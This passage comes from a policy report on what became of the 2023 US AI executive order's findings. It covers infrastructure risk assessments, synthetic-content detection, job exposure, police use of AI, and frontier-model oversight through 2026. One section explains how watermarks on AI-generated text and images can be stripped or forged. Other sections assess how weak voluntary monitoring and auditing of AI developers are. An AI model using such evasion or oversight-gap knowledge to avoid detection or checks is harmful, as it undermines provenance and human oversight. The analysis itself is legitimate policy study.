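CISA officials reasonably pointed out that there was little history from which to estimate the chance of an AI failure in a dam or a pipeline, and an invented percentage can mislead more than no estimate. But even without a percentage, an agency can often judge that one event is more likely than another. CISA's revised template of August 2024 allowed rankings as well as percentages and asked agencies to match remedies to uses of AI. GAO found that the template still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk.

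GAO's one recommendation was that Homeland Security quickly fix the guidance and template and share them with every agency that leads a sector. GAO included every agency because CISA had planned a workshop for the sectors it led and had not said whether the others would get the improvements. Homeland Security agreed and promised the new guidance by 31 March 2025. The second round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025, so agencies would have had to use the flawed template even if Biden's order had survived.

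### The second round and the missing rules

There is no public evidence that the agencies submitted a second round of assessments in January 2025 or a third in 2026. Outsiders saw almost nothing of the first round either, so the lack of public evidence means less than it would for a published report. In December 2024 Homeland Security still expected the second round on time. Trump revoked the order little more than a week before the deadline, so some agencies had probably drafted their assessments by then. But no one had to finish or submit them, and the yearly duty has *lapsed*.

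GAO's recommendation was still open in February 2026. Homeland Security told GAO that it expected to finish by 31 March 2027, two years after its original date. It attributed the delay to a review of infrastructure policy that Trump had ordered in March 2025, which paused work under National Security Memorandum 22, a separate Biden memorandum on infrastructure. It did not blame the revocation of the 2023 order. Officials expected final guidance from the review in June 2026, after which agencies would need more time to plan and act on it.

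Biden's order gave officials until late December 2024, about a month before Trump took office, to "take steps" towards making the guidelines mandatory. A few planning meetings might have satisfied that wording. On 18 December, GAO was still describing the guidelines as something operators "can follow", and there is no public sign that any agency proposed to require them. Trump's freeze on rulemaking would have halted any proposed rule within weeks, and the instruction to take steps has also lapsed.

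### The end of the AI Safety and Security Board

Biden also told Homeland Security to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise the department and infrastructure operators. Mayorkas announced the board in April 2024, with members from technology and infrastructure companies, universities, civil rights groups, and state and local government.

Its main product came out that November. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes recommendations for each layer of the AI supply chain, from cloud providers and model developers to infrastructure operators, and for the public bodies and civil society groups that protect consumers. The framework addressed a problem with the April guidelines, which were written for operators. A water company, for example, can limit what a model does in its own plant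 but usually cannot repair the model.

On 20 January 2025, Acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees, citing "misuse of resources", Reuters reported. The Board formally existed until 7 March, when Secretary Kristi Noem abolished it and seven other bodies, according to DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

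Noem acted under the same section of the Homeland Security Act that Biden had told Mayorkas to use to create the Board, and under a later Trump order on shrinking the bureaucracy rather than the repeal of the AI order. A letter to Noem published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) had objected that dismissing the members would delay work required by law. That was a strong objection for committees that Congress had created, but it gave little support for keeping the AI Board, which Congress had never required.

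Noem also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which may matter more for any future assessments. In *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners*, Friedman (2025) described the council as an important way for government and companies to work together on cybersecurity. Officials had relied partly on talks with industry for the first assessments, and one of their main problems was the lack of data on how companies used AI.

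### Staff cuts at CISA

The assessments depended on CISA more than on any other agency, because it had written the template, run the workshops and analysed the results across sectors. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported that officials were planning in April 2025 to remove about 1,300 people from the agency, though the plans were not final. The article's sources expected significant cuts at the National Risk Management Center, which had written the AI risk categories for the sector agencies.

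*Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported that nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of the workforce, had resigned or been fired by August 2026. The acting director, Nick Andersen, intended to hire 300 people, but the administration's proposed 2027 budget would eliminate nearly 900 more positions and cut over $700 million. House Democrats asked GAO to study the effects of the staffing cuts.

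In October, CISA adopted a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) found that the agency had scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. CISA was also absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. According to experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), the group could struggle to work with operators without CISA.

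The cuts may have slowed the work on AI risks, but Homeland Security blamed the policy review, not staffing, for its delay in updating the template.

### A centre for sharing threat information

The AI Action Plan has no equivalent to the yearly assessments. Its nearest proposal is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's national cyber director would set up to share information about threats to AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The financial sector has had such a centre since 1999, and other sectors have them too.

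Just over six months after the plan came out, Andersen described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, had argued against starting from scratch. The argument for using existing centres is that their members already trust them with embarrassing information.

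The case for a new assessment is that AI developers have some of the best evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gave the example of an attack that Anthropic detected by monitoring its own systems (CNAS, 2026). A power company may see only an intrusion, while the developer can see that someone is using its model to carry out the attack.

CNAS also noted that the administration's approach relies heavily on voluntary cooperation under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. The plan restated an existing aim, because CISA (2025) had issued a playbook for companies and agencies to voluntarily share information about AI security on 14 January 2025, six days before the revocation.

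A sharing centre could not replace the assessments. It would pass on warnings about attackers, which matches two of the three categories in the April guidelines. It would be much less useful for the third, failures in design and implementation, such as a model that slowly becomes less accurate without any attacker being involved. Dark Reading judged such failures far more likely to cause trouble than attacks.

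### What could require the assessments now?

Revocation affects a yearly requirement more than a finished report, because most of the work is still to be done. Secrecy made the infrastructure assessments easier to drop, because few people outside government had used the first round or would notice if there were no second.

The first round of assessments also became outdated quickly. In January 2024 the agencies had expected complex uses of AI to come later. By August 2026, according to Greig, federal agencies were warning of an "active threat" from hackers using AI-generated attack scripts against infrastructure. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published that November, describes AI agents carrying out several stages of an attack with little human help. Experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key problems. One policy option in the report is a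 rule-based or manual fallback for critical security functions when an AI system fails, similar to the fail-safe measures in the 2024 assessments.

The Homeland Security Act is one of two other existing legal bases for new assessments. As GAO pointed out, it has required each sector's lead agency since January 2021 to assess the risks to its sector and support efforts to manage them. A president cannot revoke this statutory duty. It covers risks in general, though, so an agency could comply with an assessment that includes little about AI.

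The other is National Security Memorandum 22, which Biden issued in April 2024. It called for a national infrastructure risk plan every two years. Treasury's sector plan of January 2025 refers to AI, which shows that agencies could cover AI this way. But the memorandum is a presidential document like the 2023 order, and its suspension delayed the AI template for at least two years.

A firmer solution would be for Congress to add a regular AI assessment, covering likelihood and impact, to the duties in the Homeland Security Act. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes another proposal, which would make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. CISA would then have a legal duty to assess risks to models and data centres. The Environmental Protection Agency, which leads the water sector, would still be responsible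 for the risks from a water company's use of those models.

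## The reports on synthetic content, jobs and criminal justice

Biden also asked for reports on harms from everyday uses of AI: faked images and voices, lost jobs, and mistakes by police and courts. Trump had attacked Biden's AI policy as ideological, so one might expect findings about workers and civil rights to have fared worse than findings about security.

### Synthetic content: three ways to trace a fake

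Biden had asked how to trace, label and detect AI-made media and how to prevent AI-made sexual images. NIST released a draft report on 29 April 2024, took comments until 2 June, and published the final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), that November. NIST staff reviewed published research and consulted outside experts, so the report's accuracy figures come from many separate experiments that are hard to compare.

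A watermark puts information into the content itself. Some watermarks are visible, such as a logo across a stock photograph. Others are changes that people don't notice but a program can find, such as tiny shifts in the values of chosen pixels.

Text is harder to mark because it offers fewer places to hide a mark. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word. In one scheme, a formula uses the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green words. Anyone who knows the formula can repeat the sorting and count the green words.

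If half the vocabulary is green at each step, someone writing 200 words without the scheme will use about 100 green ones. The chance that they will use 150 or more is below one in a billion. In a 20-word text, 15 or more green words will turn up by chance about one time in 50, so the same proportion is much weaker evidence.

NIST found that people could remove most current watermarks, for example by having a second model rephrase the text. In texts of about 225 words, repeated rephrasing cut the detection rate to as little as 20%, though ordinary rephrasing had little effect on detection in texts longer than about 400 words. For images, researchers proved that adding random noise and then cleaning it up with AI reliably removes any watermark that changes the pixels only slightly. Researchers have also forged watermarks, producing text that detectors attributed to someone else's watermarked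 model 80% of the time.

The software that runs a model usually adds the watermark, so anyone who runs an open-weight model with their own software can switch the watermark off.

A provenance record is information attached to a file about who or what made the file, when, and how others edited it. Anyone can alter an ordinary record, so C2PA, an industry-led coalition, has published a standard for signing records. A camera or editing program computes a digital signature from the file, its record and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file or record has changed after signing.

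The signature shows only that someone with the key signed the record, which may still be false. A thief might extract the key from a camera. Social media platforms often strip records from uploaded files, partly to protect privacy. The system also depends on people choosing to use it, so a newspaper that buys footage from an eyewitness will probably get no signed record.

Detectors look for traces that AI leaves in content, such as odd reflections in the eyes or unusually predictable wording, so they don't need the cooperation of whoever made it. Their accuracy varies enormously. For comparison, random guessing would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of real and AI-generated items.

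| Medium | Results NIST collected | Common cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 50–62% accuracy in one study, 61–70% in another | Images from an unfamiliar generator |
| Video | 62–99% accuracy | Compression, resizing and added noise |
| Audio | 50% to well above 90% accuracy | Background noise, unfamiliar generators |
| Text | Little better than chance for short texts; at about 750 words, detectors ranked an AI text above a human one about 90% of the time | Rephrasing |

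Text detectors also wrongly flag people's writing more often when English is not their first language, so a detector's score is a poor basis for accusing anyone. People are unreliable too. In a 2024 study of images, audio and video, human judges did about as well as chance at spotting synthetic content.

NIST concluded that no technique was enough on its own and suggested combining several. It also warned that a genuine photograph with a false caption would pass every technical check.

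### The missing instructions for government content

Commerce's report was meant to lead to guidance on authenticating content and detecting synthetic content, and then to the budget director's instructions on labelling government content. NIST's final report covers the purposes the order set for the guidance and came out a month before the guidance was due, so Commerce may have regarded the report as the guidance. There is no public sign that the budget office issued the labelling instructions, which were not yet due when Trump revoked the order.

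In December 2025 Representative Bill Foster drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), which would bar federal officials from publishing AI-made content without disclosing it. He probably would not have proposed this if agencies already had such a rule. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued the same month to carry out a Trump order against "woke" AI, requires the models agencies use to be accurate and politically neutral. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that agencies should apply it to image and voice tools as well, but a neutrality requirement does not oblige them to tell the public that an image is synthetic.

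The federal government has done more about deepfakes that hurt specific people. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The techniques NIST reviewed mostly apply before an image is published, when developers can filter training data, block prompts and check a model's output. The AI Action Plan also recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake testing programme into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark for forensic work.

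### Jobs: how the economists measured exposure

The Council of Economic Advisers (2024) published its first results on AI and the labor market in March 2024 and the full calculation that July, in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI was too new for its effects to show clearly in employment data, so the council's economists estimated which jobs consisted largely of tasks AI might do.

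1. They started with a Labor Department database that rates how important each of 41 general activities is to each occupation.
2. They classed 16 of the 41 activities as highly exposed to AI, following earlier work by the Pew Research Center.
3. They converted each rating into standard deviations above or below the average, so that every activity carried equal weight.
4. They subtracted the average for the other 25 activities from the average for the 16 exposed ones. The result is the occupation's exposure score.

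A score of zero means that exposed activities matter as much to the job as its other activities do. The economists called the top quarter of occupations "AI-exposed", and these employ 20% of workers.

High exposure could help or hurt a worker, since AI can assist people as well as replace them. The economists therefore calculated a second score for how difficult the 16 activities are in each job, assuming that difficult work costs more to automate. They classed exposed workers below the median on this score as potentially vulnerable. Fox Business' *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI* put that group at about 10% of the workforce.

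About 90% of engineers and architects were in AI-exposed jobs, the highest share of any group, but only 4% counted as vulnerable once the second score was considered. Vulnerable workers were most concentrated in office support and transportation. Exposure was most common among people with lower-middle earnings, and the economists warned that AI could widen inequality if it replaced those workers while helping better-paid ones.

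They found some support for this in employment data, which showed that vulnerable occupations were already growing more slowly than other exposed ones. But they could not separate the effect of AI from that of earlier computers, and did not try to predict total employment or when changes would come. The cut-off was also somewhat arbitrary because the scores have no natural break, although the broad patterns held at other sensible cut-offs.

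The assumption about difficulty is the weakest part. By 2026 the best models often completed simulated network attacks, so difficult work offers less protection than it seemed to in 2024. The list of exposed activities is easier to defend, since the Council's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with Pew's. But the two methods are similar, and their agreement does not show that either predicts job losses.

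The Labor Department's report on displaced workers does not appear to be publicly available, so nobody outside government can trace what happened to its findings.

### Retraining and the AI Workforce Hub

The Action Plan called for "rapid retraining" of workers displaced by AI, paid for with the Labor Department's discretionary funds, according to HR Dive. In August 2025 the department encouraged states to spend federal training money on AI literacy, including money for people who have lost their jobs, the National Law Review reported. A course in using AI may help a bookkeeper whose employer is adopting it, but is less obviously useful to one who has lost their job. The economists had also discussed adapting safety-net programmes and expanding assistance to workers, but the new policy concentrates on training.

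The nearest successor to the Council's research is the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub*, a planned research centre that will combine public and private data on hiring, skills, AI adoption and productivity. Its 41 founding partners include Indeed, LinkedIn, Walmart, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their data could show changes as they happen, whereas the Council had to infer them from job descriptions. But many of the partners sell AI or hiring software, and none is a trade union. Under Biden's order, AI development was supposed to build on the views of workers and unions.

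Some U.S. senators want more analysis of AI's effects. Senator Maggie Hassan's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would have the Labor Department improve its occupational forecasts and produce a forecast of AI's effects. Senator Mazie Hirono's *Workforce of the Future Act of 2025* proposes a new report on AI's impact on jobs.

### Criminal justice: face recognition

Biden had asked where the criminal justice system used AI and what limits that use needed. The Justice Department sent him a short version of its report on 29 October 2024, the deadline. The full report, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), is dated 3 December, seven weeks before the revocation. It draws on six roundtables with police, companies, researchers and civil society groups, on public comments, and on published studies.

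A face recognition system compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns the most similar faces. The department counted seven documented wrongful arrests associated with the technology, almost all of Black people. The count is certainly a minimum, since it includes only cases that became public.

Many facial recognition systems have falsely matched members of racial minorities more often than white people, but NIST's tests showed that some developers had greatly reduced the gap in the previous five years. Most pictures in those tests were well lit, with the subject facing the camera. Police often have a blurred still from a security camera, so a system that does well in the tests may be less accurate in an investigation.

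A search of more photographs is more likely to include the right person, but also more likely to include a lookalike. Suppose a system wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. A search of 100,000 photographs would produce a false match about one time in ten, and a search of 30 million would produce about 30 false matches.

The department therefore recommended that police treat a match only as a lead and find other evidence before making an arrest. It said a trained examiner, ideally from outside the case team, should review the results, and that hiding the similarity scores could make the examiner less likely to defer to the software. It also recommended that agencies set minimum standards for image quality, log every search, publish their rules, and never search for people solely because they took part in a protest.

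### Criminal justice: risk scores

Courts and prisons use risk scores to help decide whether to release someone before trial, how long a sentence to give, or how closely to supervise them on parole. Most of the scores come from conventional statistical models. The department found that they predict better than chance, and possibly better than unaided human judgement in some circumstances. But in a comparison of several tools in California, only a sixth to a quarter of people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offence.

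A tool can also be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with invented numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later arrested | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk and later arrested | 300 | 120 |
| High-risk but not arrested | 200 | 80 |
| Share of high-risk people later arrested | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people never arrested who were labelled high-risk | 40% | 10% |

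The label is equally reliable for both groups, but a person in Group A who would never be arrested is four times as likely to receive it. When the groups' arrest rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot make every such measure equal for both groups. The arrest rates may also reflect where police patrol, in which case the tool repeats that bias.

The department advised agencies to test a tool on the local population and retest it regularly. Minnesota found that a model built for the state did better than one sold nationally. The department also said that judges should see probabilities as well as labels such as "high risk", and that no AI output should be the sole basis for an arrest or a sentence.

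### Which safeguards remain

The department's report was not binding, and most American police work for states and cities, which federal memoranda on AI do not cover. The department wanted federal grant-makers to require local agencies that buy face recognition with federal money to follow these practices, but Biden left office seven weeks after the report came out.

Federal agencies have slightly more rules to follow. Memorandum M-24-10 required testing, monitoring and human oversight for face recognition until Vought replaced it in April 2025. His version keeps those general duties and still counts identifying suspects and assessing individuals' risk as high-impact uses, but it drops the separate duty to check for and reduce unequal results between demographic groups. That same month, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects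 without proven intent to discriminate. Congress's 2020 law still requires the budget office to identify ways of finding and reducing AI bias.

The duty to publish AI uses is more secure because it rests on a statute as well as on Biden's order and M-24-10, to which the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* traces it. In October 2024, the department was still working to finalize its interim 2023 policy on face recognition.

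Some of the work has moved outside government. The Council on Criminal Justice, a nonprofit, has a task force on AI led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas, and has published a summary of the department's report.

### Did security findings fare better?

| Finding or recommendation | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label and authenticate official content | Lapsed | No sign of the budget office's instructions |
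| Improve tests of deepfake detectors | Restated | Action Plan's proposed guideline and benchmark |
| Prevent AI-made sexual images | Restated in part | Take It Down Act, which acts after publication |
| Measure AI's effects on jobs | Restated | AI Workforce Hub |
| Identify workers in simpler exposed jobs as most vulnerable | Lapsed | No sign that officials still use the Council's measure |
| Help displaced workers | Restated in part | Money for retraining, without wider assistance |
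| Publish inventories of AI uses | Continued | Still required by statute |
| Test police AI and keep people in charge | Restated | Vought's memorandum, for federal agencies only |
| Check for unequal errors between groups | Lapsed | Duty missing from Vought's memorandum |

Findings about workers did not do noticeably worse than findings about security, so the difference is narrower than the political argument suggests. Trump's officials took up retraining and research on jobs, while the yearly infrastructure assessments and the thresholds for open-weight models lapsed despite their security purpose.

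Findings about unequal treatment fared worse than findings about security. Trump's officials dropped checks for unequal errors from the rules for federal agencies, and the clearest reversal since the revocation concerns the equity duty of Chief AI Officers. They let many security recommendations lapse but never ordered the opposite. Most of the work that continued under its own name was also about security, such as DNA screening and Treasury's projects with the banks.

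The comparison is rough because it rests on a few dozen recommendations and some of the labels are debatable. Some of the security work also had more time. Treasury and the banks had ten months to start on their list before Trump took office, while the Justice Department had seven weeks.

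## Government testing of advanced models, from the reports' advice to the 2026 accord

The CBRN report and NTIA's report on open weights both relied on the government's ability to find out what the newest models could do. Homeland Security wanted officials to write the standards for testing them, and NTIA wanted officials to collect evidence and act on it. To learn what the models could do, the Biden administration ordered companies to report to the Commerce Department, which also set up an institute that tested models with their developers' consent. The reporting duty ended when the 2023 order was revoked. The institute has survived under two new names, and in 2026 the White House added other voluntary arrangements.

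### What companies had to report

In section 4.2 of the order, Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed that it intended to. According to the text in the Federal Register, each company had to keep the government informed about three subjects:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
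- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to make it safer

NIST had not yet written that guidance. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: helping people outside governments obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run such tests, so at first a company that tested less would have had less to report.

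Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Biden let Commerce decide which models and clusters to cover, and he set temporary thresholds until it did. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report any cluster whose machines shared one data centre and a very fast network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

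At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster just large enough to require reporting would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations, and about 17 minutes to reach the biological threshold. Real clusters run more slowly. At a third of that speed, reaching 10^26 operations would take about five weeks.

Counting operations is useful because a company can estimate the number before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. NTIA had criticized the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model because small models were overtaking larger, older ones, and a limit on operations has a similar flaw. As developers learn to get more capability from each operation, dangerous abilities can appear in models below the threshold.

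### The proposed rule and the Defense Production Act

A president needs a statute to impose a reporting duty on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that is best known for letting presidents make factories fill defence orders first. It also lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

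Commerce tested the reporting with a survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Companies would have had to report to Commerce every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. Commerce expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies. The comment period ended in October 2024, and Trump's freeze on rulemaking stopped the proposal in January 2025.

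Critics of the legal basis argued that the Act exists to keep the country supplied in an emergency, whereas Commerce wanted to monitor the safety of a commercial product. Biden had tried to meet this objection by saying he aimed for the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". That argument is fairly strong for the security of model weights, since the armed forces cannot rely on a model that an enemy has stolen or tampered with. It is much weaker for tests of whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon, because a chatbot that can do so could be fully available to the Pentagon and still endanger everyone else. Defenders have a better answer in the Act itself, where Congress defined national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

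Critics also objected that a president should not start regulating the AI industry through a law written for steel and munitions when Congress had been debating AI legislation. Defenders replied that Commerce had used the same power for decades to survey defence suppliers, and that companies would not need permission to train a model. Both points are correct, but the earlier surveys mostly described an industry at one time, and a quarterly report with no end date would have gone further.

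Some companies also worried about handing over trade secrets and details of their security. The Act restricts officials from disclosing confidential business information, but that does not stop hackers from stealing it from the department's files.

No court settled these questions before Trump revoked the order. The duty has lapsed, but he did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could impose the duty again if Congress keeps renewing the Act's temporary powers.

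### Why the AI Safety Institute survived

Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The order assigned Commerce and NIST much of the work the institute took on, such as writing guidelines for red-teaming and creating benchmarks for dangerous abilities, but did not mention an institute. Commerce placed the institute inside NIST, which Congress had already authorized to work on AI standards and measurement. Revoking the order therefore removed some of the institute's tasks but not its legal basis.

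The institute also had no power over companies, so Trump's officials could not object to it on that ground. It tested models under voluntary agreements that gave it access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024. The agreements did not depend on the reporting duty, so they could continue without it.

The same informality made the institute easy to change. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told it to focus on fewer dangers, mainly hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and also to assess foreign systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

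The testing appears to have changed less than the institute's new name suggests. CAISI kept the institute's role as the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, and its list of dangers overlaps heavily with the CBRN report. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. CAISI's public evaluations of open-weight models, most of them Chinese, came from its new duty to assess foreign systems.

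### CAISI's difficulties in 2026

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration hired a new director for CAISI and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

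CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its findings on the safety of certain AI systems. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. By November, the agency had its third name, CAISSI, because Trump had told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

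Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the critics' concern would be easier to dismiss if the centre were still publishing, because outsiders could then compare its results with what officials said about them.

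### The order cancelled in May and signed in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had made a breakthrough in cybersecurity. The White House then drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity, which Trump planned to sign on 21 May. He called off the signing after technology leaders had already gathered at the White House, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues' *New AI Executive Order* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that he was worried the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, attributed the reversal to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser.

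Trump privately signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The biggest change shortened the period for government review before a model's release. The draft had asked developers to submit models up to 90 days in advance, and the signed order cut this to 30 after industry representatives argued that a longer review would delay products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

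The law firm Skadden explains the procedure in an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*:

1. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main agency for electronic intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".
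3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before a wider release.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners" chosen in collaboration with the government, and only later to everyone.

This is the closest the government has come to the thresholds that Homeland Security and NTIA recommended. It is also better targeted than the 2023 computing-power threshold because it measures what a model can do. But officials can run such a test only once a model exists, whereas under Biden's reporting requirement they would have learned of a large training run in advance. The NSA's threshold also covers only hacking and is not public.

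Trump also told Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. CISA, despite its staff cuts, was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence. NTIA had suggested strengthening the systems attackers target as an alternative to restricting models.

### How voluntary is the review?

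Trump stated in the order that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Levi and colleagues found no penalties for a company that stays out, but thought such a company might be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April together amount to a licensing system, although no single step creates one. The June order's disclaimer does not refute this, because a company can face real pressure without a legal duty. But "licensing" is too strong a word for the order alone, since a licensing system usually gives an official the power to refuse permission and the order gives nobody that power.

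The disagreement is hard to resolve because the White House has not published the detailed rules. An official said in August that they were final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but they were still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

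The rule Commerce proposed in 2024 would have been compulsory, but anyone could read the proposal and comment on it, and a company could have challenged the final version in court. The 2026 framework places fewer legal obligations on companies, but outsiders have fewer ways to check how officials use it.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

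The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" is consistent with either view.

Callahan's objection to vague voluntary rules, which she had seen fail in online advertising, also applies to the accord. The one-page accord has little room for detail, so its value depends on what the companies and officials add to it.

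### The December timetable

On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December, its leaders met with the six companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, which had not set any.

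By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

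The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet all its deadlines before an auditor had examined any model.

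The auditors' independence is also uncertain, because each company will choose and pay its own. Public companies pay their financial auditors too, but a regulator inspects those auditors and the law limits what other business they can do with a client. The published commitments include no comparable safeguards. They also don't specify a common standard for the auditors to apply, although Homeland Security had wanted the government to supply one for testing.

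### The 2023 duty and the 2026 commitments compared

| | Reporting duty, 2023 | Executive order, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies training, or planning to train, models above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large clusters | Developers of models that the NSA designates, if they choose to take part | Six named companies |
| What must be disclosed | Training plans, protection of weights, red-team results, location and power of clusters | Nothing, though developers may give the government early access to a model | A roadmap for technical controls |
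| Who checks | Commerce receives the reports, but companies run the tests | Government agencies test the model | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| What happens on a breach | Fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for wilful refusal | No penalty, but a possible disadvantage in government contracts | No penalty; Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding" |

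The accord asks companies to do some things that Biden had not required. Under section 4.2, a company could have run its own tests and reported the results without ever hiring an outside auditor. But officials would have received information from every company above the threshold, including any that preferred not to cooperate. The accord covers only companies that signed it. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, and the December meeting set dates but did not provide for a federal inspector.

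In principle, the June order offers the best check because government experts can examine the model themselves. But developers can decline, and those with something to hide have the most reason to.

### Earlier advice or newer events?

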